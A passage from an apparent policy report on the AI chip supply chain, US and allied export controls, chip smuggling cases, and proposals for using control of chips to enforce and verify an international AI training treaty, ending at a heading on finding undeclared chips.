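Factories use light to print chip designs onto silicon. For the finest patterns they need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine produces the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and steers it with mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. ASML took roughly two decades to get from early research to reliable production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had a prototype that produced the light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese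 government wanted the prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

A factory without EUV can use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the same layer several times. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes fairly advanced chips this way. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors, so each silicon wafer yields fewer working chips.

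TSMC earns about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue and makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. A wafer spends around three months in its factories, so chips would keep arriving for months after a treaty stopped new orders. TSMC already knew how to make the chips when it announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020, but volume production there didn't begin until the end of 2024. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, hopes to start production in 2027 with technology from IBM and machines from ASML. A country that could get neither the technology nor the machines would need much longer.

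An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked so that data reaches the processor quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. TSMC then does most of the packaging, mounting the processor and the memory side by side on one base.

Assembly is much easier to enter. Foxconn and other Taiwanese firms build most AI servers, but many smaller companies can do it too. Finally, cloud companies install the servers and rent them out. xAI set up its first 100,000 chips in 122 days, although it started with an existing building.

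The shares below are approximate industry figures for 2025 or early 2026. The times are rough estimates based on the examples above, for a newcomer with plenty of money but no help from the established firms.

| Stage | Main holders | Share | Time for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA (United States) | 75% | ten years or more |
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | over 60% of AI computing capacity | two to three years, longer for software |
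| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | ten to twenty years |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 70% of contract chipmaking | five to ten years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | nearly 100% | five years or more |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | most | two to four years |
| Server assembly | Foxconn (Taiwan) | 40% of AI servers | one to two years |
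| Cloud rental | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (United States) | 60% of all cloud infrastructure | one to two years |

China has a chokepoint of its own, since it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which chip-making machines and many other products contain. In October 2025 it threatened to restrict their export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, had just extended its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it. Washington soon agreed to a truce, and BIS suspended the extension for a year, six weeks after announcing it (BIS, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). A treaty that relied on such controls would be weak, because one government could trade them away.

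### American, Dutch and Japanese controls

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send the most powerful AI chips to China. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of operations it can do per second with their precision. Chip designers responded by making slightly weaker chips for China, and BIS tightened the limits in October 2023.

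Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government also claims authority over many goods made abroad with American technology or tools. Bosch, a German company, agreed in June 2026 to a $36 million penalty for shipping foreign-made sensors and software worth twice that amount to Huawei, a Chinese company, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*. Because so many chip factories use American equipment, the rule covers most of the supply chain, whether or not a factory's own government agrees.

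The controls on equipment and memory are meant to stop China from replacing the chips it cannot buy. BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more manufacturing equipment to its controls in December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). In August 2025 it ended an exemption that had let a few foreign companies send American equipment to their factories in China without a licence. It said it would license what those factories needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or modernise.

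The Netherlands has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China, and requires licences for the better DUV machines. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment since July 2023. The United States had restricted its own firms first, and then extended its rules to more equipment, apparently to match the Dutch and Japanese rules, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

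The three governments disagree about how far to go. A bill in the US Congress, the Match Act, would let Washington directly restrict exports from other countries, particularly ASML's sales and servicing of DUV machines in China. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma travelled to Washington in June to lobby against it (IO+, *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*, 2026). That month, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that one of its best machines might have reached China, and ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there. Servicing could matter as much as sales, because the machines need spare parts and specialists for as long as they are in use.

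Factories can also be deceived about who ordered a chip. Before 2025, TSMC made at least two million processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon that go into chips) that ended up with Huawei through another customer. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Factories must now presume that an advanced chip falls under the AI controls unless they can show otherwise, for example because BIS trusts the designer. The rule of November 2026 left them fewer ways to do so. Designers from most countries outside a group of American allies cannot get the easier "authorized" status, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli firms without prior approval will be affected immediately.

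### Licensed chips that hardly reached China

The Trump administration has relaxed some controls while tightening others. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

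Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on US-approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. China and Macau together may receive at most half as many of these chips as American customers buy for use in the United States. The sales must not reduce US supply, buyers must screen whoever uses the chips, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country.

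The Chinese government then slowed purchases. In May ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none, and the buyers had withdrawn after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips and reportedly feared that the American ones had hidden vulnerabilities. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. The first chips arrived in August, after Beijing began issuing import licences. Even then, most of the chips that the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

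Nvidia sold licensed chips of this generation worth $2.4 billion to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them to China, but gave no reason. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200 chips are waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That count is hard to reconcile with the sales figure, because at $30,000 each the chips would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of them, or the count may be too high.

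China's leaders apparently accept slower AI development now to depend less on a rival later, so access to American chips is worth less to them than the chips' quality suggests. Anyone hoping to win China's agreement to a treaty by offering chips would have to offer a supply that Washington could not cut off at will.

### The November rule on rented chips

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to its subsidiary in another country. BIS confirmed this in May 2026 (Wise 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*). But the same company could rent the chips from somebody else's data centre in, for example, Malaysia. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover services that only provide computing capacity.

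BIS released a rule against large rentals in mid-November and put it into force on 19 November. Its purpose, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to prevent companies from evading existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The rule does five main things:

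- Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies from China, Russia, Iran or about 20 other places access to more than 12 million TPP in total.
- Linked data centres that share work count as one, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting a job among them.
- A data centre that already serves such customers above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
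- A supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre refuses to tell, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the supplier reports to BIS every month.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips that a data centre bought years ago can fall under the rule if the data centre takes on new customers. Export controls normally end once the goods arrive, but a treaty would have to track how people use the chips for as long as the chips work.

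The limit of 12 million TPP corresponds to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, those chips would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days. A Chinese company could therefore exceed the cap in the MIRI draft within six weeks without anyone needing a licence. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years, so the rule can keep Chinese companies from training frontier models on rented chips, but enforcing the MIRI cap would require a much lower limit.

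Systems that only recommend products or content are also exempt. A supplier has to report such an arrangement to BIS, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the chips in a social media company's cluster rank videos or train a model. BIS may also grant licences for rentals above the limit, since it reviews applications case by case.

American courts may ultimately decide whether the rule stands. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the 2018 export control law lets BIS regulate a computing service. BIS had earlier supported a bill that would have given it this power, but Congress has not passed the bill. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the rule.

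The new rule also replaces the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and nobody enforced. That rule would have required licences worldwide, with exceptions, and controlled the export of some advanced models' parameters. The United States now controls the chips but no longer has a specific control on the models developers train with them.

Enforcement still depends mainly on customers' paperwork and suppliers' checks. The November rule does not require chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exporters to build such location checks into advanced chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. These disclosures would be useful under a treaty because inspectors could compare them with the exporters'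 records.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to bring friendly countries with important technology firms, minerals or energy into one supply network for AI. By June 2026 its members included Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany, India, Britain and the EU, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not on the published list.

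On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories agree that protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure is a matter of national security, and plan five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and AI security. They also want to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own export rules. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to Anews.

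Governments made these arrangements and the export controls for their own security and advantage. None of them commits a government to an AI treaty, to limits on its own training runs or to inspections at home. When BIS published its November rule, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, praised it, saying it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Helberg said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

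The states that would have to withhold chips under a treaty now meet regularly and have begun to agree on what to protect. But unlike the nuclear suppliers' rules, the San Francisco Declaration does not make inspections a condition of sale. China would have good reason to distrust a treaty whose supply rules came from a group formed partly to stay ahead of the country.

### How many chips get through

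Smugglers usually set up a company in a third country, buy servers that are legal there and send them on to China. Since nobody declares these sales, estimates vary widely. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They started from deals that journalists had uncovered and tried to allow for those still hidden. The evidence for individual deals is fairly good, but the total depends heavily on what share of smuggling one assumes journalists uncover.

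In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. At the price Scher and colleagues use, about $31,000 per chip, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of servers to China. A buyer in Southeast Asia had ordered about $2.5 billion worth, and according to the indictment the accused put dummy servers in a warehouse to fool auditors. If that is true, treaty inspectors would have to check that servers run, not just count them.

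American officials disagree about how strictly to enforce the rules. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that several agencies wanted to put Megaspeed, a customer of Nvidia, on a list of suspected smugglers. Senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why the Commerce Department had not acted after a classified warning about the company in May (UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026)). The suspicions about Megaspeed remain unproven. The November rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS issued it. Earlier in the year, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

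Companies that get caught are fined years after the sale. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, shipped machines worth $126 million to a blacklisted Chinese company through South Korea in 2021 and 2022. It settled in February 2026 for $252 million, which is twice the value of the shipments and the legal maximum. A supplier whose profit is half the sale price would have a net loss of one and a half times the price if it were caught and fined at that rate, so by the earlier formula a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Fines are less of a deterrent to smugglers who can close one shell company and open another.

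### What China makes itself

China's own production matters more in the long run, because no supplier can withhold it. Huawei designs the most important Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC manufactures them. According to James, domestic chips had captured most of the Chinese market by August 2026. But China was keeping most foreign chips out, so market share is a poor guide to how many domestic chips there are.

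Independent forecasts for 2026 suggest that memory is the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, could produce about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so this would be enough for about 250,000 chips. Bloomberg reported that month that Huawei planned to make around 600,000 of them, which would need 4.8 million stacks. Huawei could make up the difference only with smuggled memory or memory it had stockpiled before the American ban.

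An Ascend 910C does about 80% as many operations a second as an H100, so 250,000 of them equal about 200,000 H100s. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected in December 2025 that Huawei's output in 2026 would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, and that the share would fall in 2027. Other Chinese firms also make AI chips. All these forecasts predate any progress CXMT and SMIC made during 2026, but China would still have to increase its production many times over to catch up.

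How tight the controls are depends on what they are meant to prevent. The table compares several sources of computing power available to Chinese developers with the MIRI draft's cap and the training of Grok 4. It assumes somebody can use all the chips together and that each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
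|---|---|---|---|
| Rental just below the licence limit | 750 | 39 days | 53 years |
| Chips in the Texas case | 5,000 | 6 days | 8 years |
| Smuggled chips in 2024, middle estimate | 140,000 | 5 hours | 103 days |
| Ascend 910C output in 2026, limited by memory | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 72 days |
| H200 chips reported in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 69 minutes | 24 days |

Many separate buyers own the smuggled chips, and no developer can gather a whole year's production in one cluster, so the real times would be longer. The controls have probably kept China well behind the United States in total computing power. But a government could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP with a tiny fraction of the chips that China already has, and cutting off new supplies would not remove those chips.

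## Using control of chips to bring states into a treaty

Several authors argue that control of the AI chip supply has to come before an enforceable treaty, or at least together with it. A treaty needs a reward for joining, a penalty for leaving and a count of the chips each state owns, and whoever controls the supply can provide all three. However, cutting off a government's supply does not stop it from using the chips it already has.

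The argument depends on governments acting soon. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely hardware is to spread and the bottlenecks in its production are to loosen. They recommend that governments start tracking chips now and keep chip-making within a small group of countries, well before anybody signs a treaty.

### Why chips

Governments could also withhold things other than chips. Macron's suggestion of tying market access to safety principles works the same way, but it mainly threatens companies that sell abroad. States could also refuse each other access to AI models, but software costs almost nothing to copy, as Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

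Suppliers can also limit chip sales without stopping them entirely. In 2024 Nvidia sold about 960,000 H20 chips, a model it had designed for China to comply with American limits. Epoch AI estimates that together they had only as much computing power as about 144,000 H100s. Belfield suggests another intermediate option: selling customers who may not be trustworthy chips that cannot be connected into large clusters.

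Chips are easier to count when the suppliers are few and publish accounts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 680,000 H100 and H200 chips in the last quarter of 2024, with a likely range of 580,000 to 797,000. For Huawei's Ascend 910C in the first quarter of 2024, its range is 6,250 to 25,000, and it advises readers not to take even that range literally. Outsiders can also find many of the data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites, in September 2026. A treaty organisation with access to the sellers' records could presumably make much better estimates, but only for chips from sellers who cooperate.

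### Four routes from chips to a treaty

Aguirre's route starts in the United States. In his example, the president asks every company that is based there, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The US government urges other governments to do the same and signals that it may end its own pause if they refuse. Within about a year, companies must register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and large clusters need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The governor is by default the company that sold the chips. A custodian reports the total computation to an American agency.

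The United States, China and the other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement only after that. They set up an agency like the IAEA, require the same features in chips made at home and restrict exports of high-end hardware to countries that stay out. Eventually the chips report directly to the agency, which agrees on limits with its members and can later lower or raise them.

Aguirre thinks that, even with hardware controls, at least the United States and China must each decide for its own reasons not to build superintelligence. The agreement then reassures each that the other is not cheating. He wrote in March 2025, when no model he knew of had reached 10²⁷ FLOP. One rough outside estimate now puts Anthropic's Mythos at about that level, so the pause he proposes as a first step might interrupt current work as well as future projects.

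Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement has four phases. First, makers and sellers would report each transfer of an advanced chip to a registry, which could start with six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Second, members would establish a chain of custody, making the last recorded holder of a missing chip responsible for it, and auditors would check a random sample. Third, members would require security features in new chips. Fourth, they would refuse to supply large quantities of the best chips to states outside his proposed International AI Agency.

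He takes this link from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that later complied could buy chips again. The agreement would not affect most of the chip industry, since he and his co-authors estimate that fewer than one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip. He finished the paper in September 2024 and published it in July 2025. He thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China.

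The same alliance is the core of O'Keefe's (2024) plan, *Chips for Peace*, which is named after Eisenhower's offer of civilian nuclear technology. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits and jointly keep non-members from undercutting them. O'Keefe writes that the power to exclude states from chips and data centres "undergirds the whole agreement". A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

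O'Keefe is more specific than the others about the reward. Poorer members could choose among cheap access to AI models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training for their own experts, and cash. He wants these countries to take the lead in defining what they receive, because many of them feel that the IAEA's similar programmes fell short. But a state could accept a shipment of chips, then leave the treaty and keep them, so the benefits need to be ones that the other members can withdraw, such as reserved capacity in a data centre abroad.

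Scher and colleagues write the supply rules into the treaty itself. Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, the technical body tracks every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory it cannot monitor must stop making them. The technical body normally approves chip sales to parties and refuses sales to non-parties. The council can also cap yearly production so that owners can replace old chips and expand modestly, but not stockpile.

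The draft is much stricter about the machines that make chips. Every sale needs the consensus of the council, even if the buyer and seller are both parties to the treaty. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip adds computing capacity for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips for many. They particularly worry that a state could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. A party that leaves would have to hand over or disable its chip-making equipment and its large clusters. Parties that want more certainty could put switches in each other's clusters, or place important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them.

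The council at first consists of the United States and China, so Article VI would let China block new ASML machines for factories in Arizona and let the United States block them for factories in Shanghai. If each used its veto, the present distribution of chip factories would stay as it is. That would suit the United States far better than China, which would surely ask for something in exchange.

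| | Who acts first | When outsiders lose access to chips | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | the United States, at home | after a US-Chinese agreement | founding member |
| Belfield | the United States and its allies | last of four phases | probably outside |
| O'Keefe | the United States and its allies | from the start | outside at first, perhaps admitted later |
| Scher and colleagues | the United States and China together | when the treaty takes effect | founding member with a veto |

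Scher and colleagues also sketch six stages that could lead to their treaty and beyond it, though they call the sequence hypothetical and do not specifically recommend it. In the first stage, the United States and China issue a joint declaration, begin to track chips and make limited declarations about them. In the second, they confidentially tell each other once a year where their data centres are and how much capacity they have, and announce large training runs in advance. In the third, they negotiate limits and test inspections. The treaty, with its supply rules, follows in the fourth. The last two stages deal with making superintelligence safe and then introducing it. The two governments are still near the beginning of this sequence, since they have a dialogue and a channel for incidents but have announced no exchange of data on chips.

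### The states that would have to refuse a sale

The United States cannot impose any of this alone. Belfield wrote in 2024 that Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea take part in the present export controls because they share American concerns about China and value their alliance with the United States. These motives fit a treaty less well than they fit a policy of keeping chips from China, because the treaty would have China on its council and might require the same countries to deny chips to India or Saudi Arabia.

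Fewer of these countries are needed to cut off a state's chips than to guarantee its supply. If Taiwan refuses to make chips for a state, an offer of Dutch chipmaking machines would help that state little in the next few years. Assured deliveries, however, depend on every country that controls a chokepoint, and on each of their future governments. The suppliers' threats are therefore more credible than their promises. China already has reason to think that Washington would stop deliveries in a later dispute, and a Dutch or Taiwanese signature would not remove that risk.

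The Dutch government lobbied against the American bill that would have taken away its power to make decisions about ASML's older machines. It also has money at stake, since China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Under the MIRI draft, it would give up that power to a council on which it has no seat. O'Keefe expects allies to want formal procedures that restrain the more powerful members, so his proposal suits the Dutch government better.

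South Korea is exposed to pressure from both the United States and China. Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China that need American permission for new equipment and Chinese permission for almost everything else. Japan's industry depends on Chinese minerals, and China held back rare earths during a territorial dispute with Japan in 2010. South Korea and Japan would both want to know who would compensate them if China retaliated.

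Taiwan has the most to lose. Many Taiwanese regard the world's dependence on TSMC as a reason for other countries to help defend the island, and a cap on chip production would weaken that reason. The MIRI draft also creates a problem for Taiwan through its presumption against sending chip-making equipment to "entities outside a Party State". Taiwan could not sign as a state, so on a literal reading TSMC would need special authorisation for each new machine, and China could block that authorisation. To avoid this, the separate declaration that Scher and colleagues propose for Taiwan would have to treat the island as a party for trade purposes.

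Even a government that supports export controls cannot guarantee that all its companies will obey them. O'Keefe compares the early form of his scheme to COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated controls on their exports to the communist bloc. Japan and Norway both belonged to it, yet in the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company secretly sold the Soviet Union machinery for making quieter submarine propellers.

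### How far a state would fall behind

Suppose that two states each have a million H100-equivalents and that suppliers cut one of them off. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means that it doubles every nine months. When additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total grows at the same rate, so after t years the supplied state has

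2.5ᵗ million H100-equivalents.

The other state has only the chips it had before the cut-off. Its stock grew so quickly before then that 60% of the chips are less than a year old and 84% are less than two. If each chip works for five years, few will wear out soon.

The last column of the table compares the same state with treaty members whose capacity grows by only 10% a year because the treaty caps chip production.

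| Years after the cut-off | Supplied state (millions) | Cut-off state (millions) | Cut-off state's capacity relative to the supplied state | The same, if a treaty holds members to 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.98 | 39% | 89% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.95 | 15% | 78% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 0.85 | 5% | 64% |

Nobody knows whether the industry can find the money and electricity to keep growing at this pace for three more years. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. If the pace holds, a state that wants to compete at the frontier would struggle badly after a year and be almost unable to compete after three. This supports Belfield's claim that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, since a stockpile soon becomes small compared with what everyone else is buying.

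But a treaty is supposed to stop states from reaching a dangerous level of ability, and that level stays the same however many chips other states buy. If the state without supplies put a tenth of its original million chips on one project, at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, it could repeat Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days. It could exceed the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. After three years, a tenth of its remaining chips would be about 85,000, but if methods had improved threefold a year and the state had learned of the improvements, it would need only a 27th of the computation and could train a model as good as Grok 4 in about six days.

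Cutting off supplies would also take effect too slowly to stop a quick violation. A state that broke the limits and finished its project within a year would still have 98% of its chips at the end. In the earlier calculation, the cut-off adds to the penalty for being caught but does little to lengthen the breakout time.

China is the case that matters most. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If that total has since grown 2.5-fold, it is now about 37 million, and China has roughly 3.7 million of them. If China were cut off from foreign chips, Huawei could still make about 200,000 a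 year, limited by its memory supply, which would be enough to replace the chips that wear out over the next three years. China would therefore keep its present capacity, though as American capacity grew, China's would fall from about a seventh of it to less than a hundredth. A tenth of China's present capacity could repeat Grok 4's training run in under six weeks.

The table's last column shows a weakness in enforcing a treaty this way. Being cut off from new chips hurts a state mainly because others are expanding quickly. If the treaty works and members hardly expand, a state cut off for three years still has nearly two thirds as much capacity as they do. The threat becomes serious only in the fourth and fifth years, when most of the state's chips wear out. The treaty also reduces the reward for joining, since members may not use their chips to train frontier models.

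Chips that stop working unless somebody renews their licence would make the threat more immediate. Aguirre's governor could withhold permission, and Scher and colleagues mention a licence that several parties would have to approve. If all chips sold from now on had such a lock and sales kept growing as before, chips without one would make up 40% of the world's capacity after a year and only 6% after three. But nearly all of today's 37 million chips would still exist, and a state that planned to cheat would hold on to them. China might refuse to buy locked chips, given its reported fears about hidden vulnerabilities in American chips. It would probably accept a lock only if it held one of the keys to everybody else's chips as well.

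### Control first or agreement first

One argument for tightening controls first is that suppliers can offer China more in negotiations while it still needs foreign chips and machines than they can once its own factories catch up. Controls also slow China down during negotiations, and governments can introduce them without the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate. Belfield adds that Washington and its allies will probably keep the controls anyway, so using them to support a treaty later would add little burden.

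The American controls have not made China more willing to bargain so far. Allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 did not restore China's dependence on American chips, because Beijing held buyers back. This suggests that denying access for a few years can permanently reduce its value. China had set targets for self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022, so the controls did not create this policy, but they did give Huawei customers who would probably have preferred Nvidia.

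Banning chip sales to China makes Chinese alternatives more profitable, but those alternatives are harder to produce if sales of chipmaking machines are banned. Suppliers who want to keep their influence should therefore sell some chips and hardly any machines, which is close to the rule in Article VI. However, every chip sold also adds to the stock that a violator could use. Renting out capacity in monitored data centres abroad avoids this, because the owner can end the rental at once. Washington's rule of November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to large rentals of this kind, so Washington gives up one of the few rewards that could be withdrawn without anybody entering China.

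O'Keefe concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken his plan unless the members admitted China. Nuclear history gives some reason to admit it early. The Baruch Plan failed, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included Moscow from the start, has lasted. The group's members did not make full inspections a general condition of sale until 1992. The delay let some states buy technology on weak terms, but by then most buyers had already accepted the treaty on which the condition rested.

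Without such a treaty, a joint refusal to sell chips looks like a cartel of rich countries. Belfield acknowledges that critics would compare his agreement to the NPT, which divides states into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not, and that large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. To the charge that his plan is hostile to China, he replies that the controls then in place cut China off entirely, whereas his plan would offer it a way to regain access. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2024, because China can buy H200s without accepting any inspection. A published standard that any state could meet, and that suppliers also had to meet, would better answer the complaint.

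Governments that expect a treaty to limit chips will order as many as they can before it takes effect. If nobody is recording sales by then, inspectors will never know how many chips they missed. A registry of sales would reduce this problem without limiting what anyone can buy. The suppliers could start one now and keep their controls on chipmaking machines while the United States and China negotiate the limits that would decide who may buy chips.

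None of the plans gives the suppliers a practical way to discipline the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off its supplies together, and a halt by TSMC alone would do great damage. But all four rely on American military protection, and Taiwan could hardly risk losing it to stop a prohibited training run in the United States. Control of chips can help to bring in states such as the United Arab Emirates or Brazil, and for some years it may influence China. American compliance would have to depend on something else, most likely China's ability to check it and to abandon its own limits if the United States broke the treaty.

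## Checking compliance

To trust each other's compliance, the United States and China would both need to know how many AI chips the other has, where they are and what they are computing. Inspectors must first count the chips, since they cannot monitor chips they do not know about. They then look for undeclared chips, track new ones from the factory, check what the chips are doing, and watch for research that would let a cheater use fewer chips.

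Most proposals focus on chips that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, including work from RAND and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Two of the eight, Aguirre's plan and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, contain no measures for finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as methods improve and a violation takes fewer chips.

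### Declaring the chips

Article V of the MIRI draft covers every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party must gather these clusters in declared sites and give the technical body a register of them. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, the links between them and, where possible, their serial numbers. Parties update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction, so an owner cannot report a chip as broken and secretly keep it.

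Big data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters may have to move them into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues want small clusters moved because they think today's chips are not secure enough to monitor reliably from a distance.

Inspectors can compare the registers with the manufacturers' records:

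missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips declared.

For a single country, they would also add imports and subtract exports. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has already used public data to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could reduce the number unaccounted for to roughly a million. Even a register that was 99% complete would miss about 200,000 chips.

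In the alleged Super Micro smuggling scheme, dummy servers carried copied labels and serial-number stickers, and one of the accused posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors check in advance who will meet them and test whether the equipment runs. A chip that is switched on can also prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it, which is much harder to copy than a sticker.

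A register needs no new technology, but the 120 days look tight. Scher and colleagues expect to locate large data centres within days or weeks, but moving thousands of small clusters may require new buildings. They mention staged deadlines as an alternative, with 10 days for sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. This would match the inspectors' capacity better but give the most time to owners of small clusters, which are the easiest to hide.

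The register reveals little new about the largest commercial sites, since Epoch AI has found many of them from public sources. Military sites are more sensitive, and Iran's complaint that nuclear inspections help attackers would also apply to a list of addresses. The two sides in START I had a similar worry, so they exchanged the coordinates and site plans of their nuclear weapons in a classified agreement. The parties to an AI treaty could likewise publish national totals and keep the addresses confidential.

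### Finding the chips nobody declared

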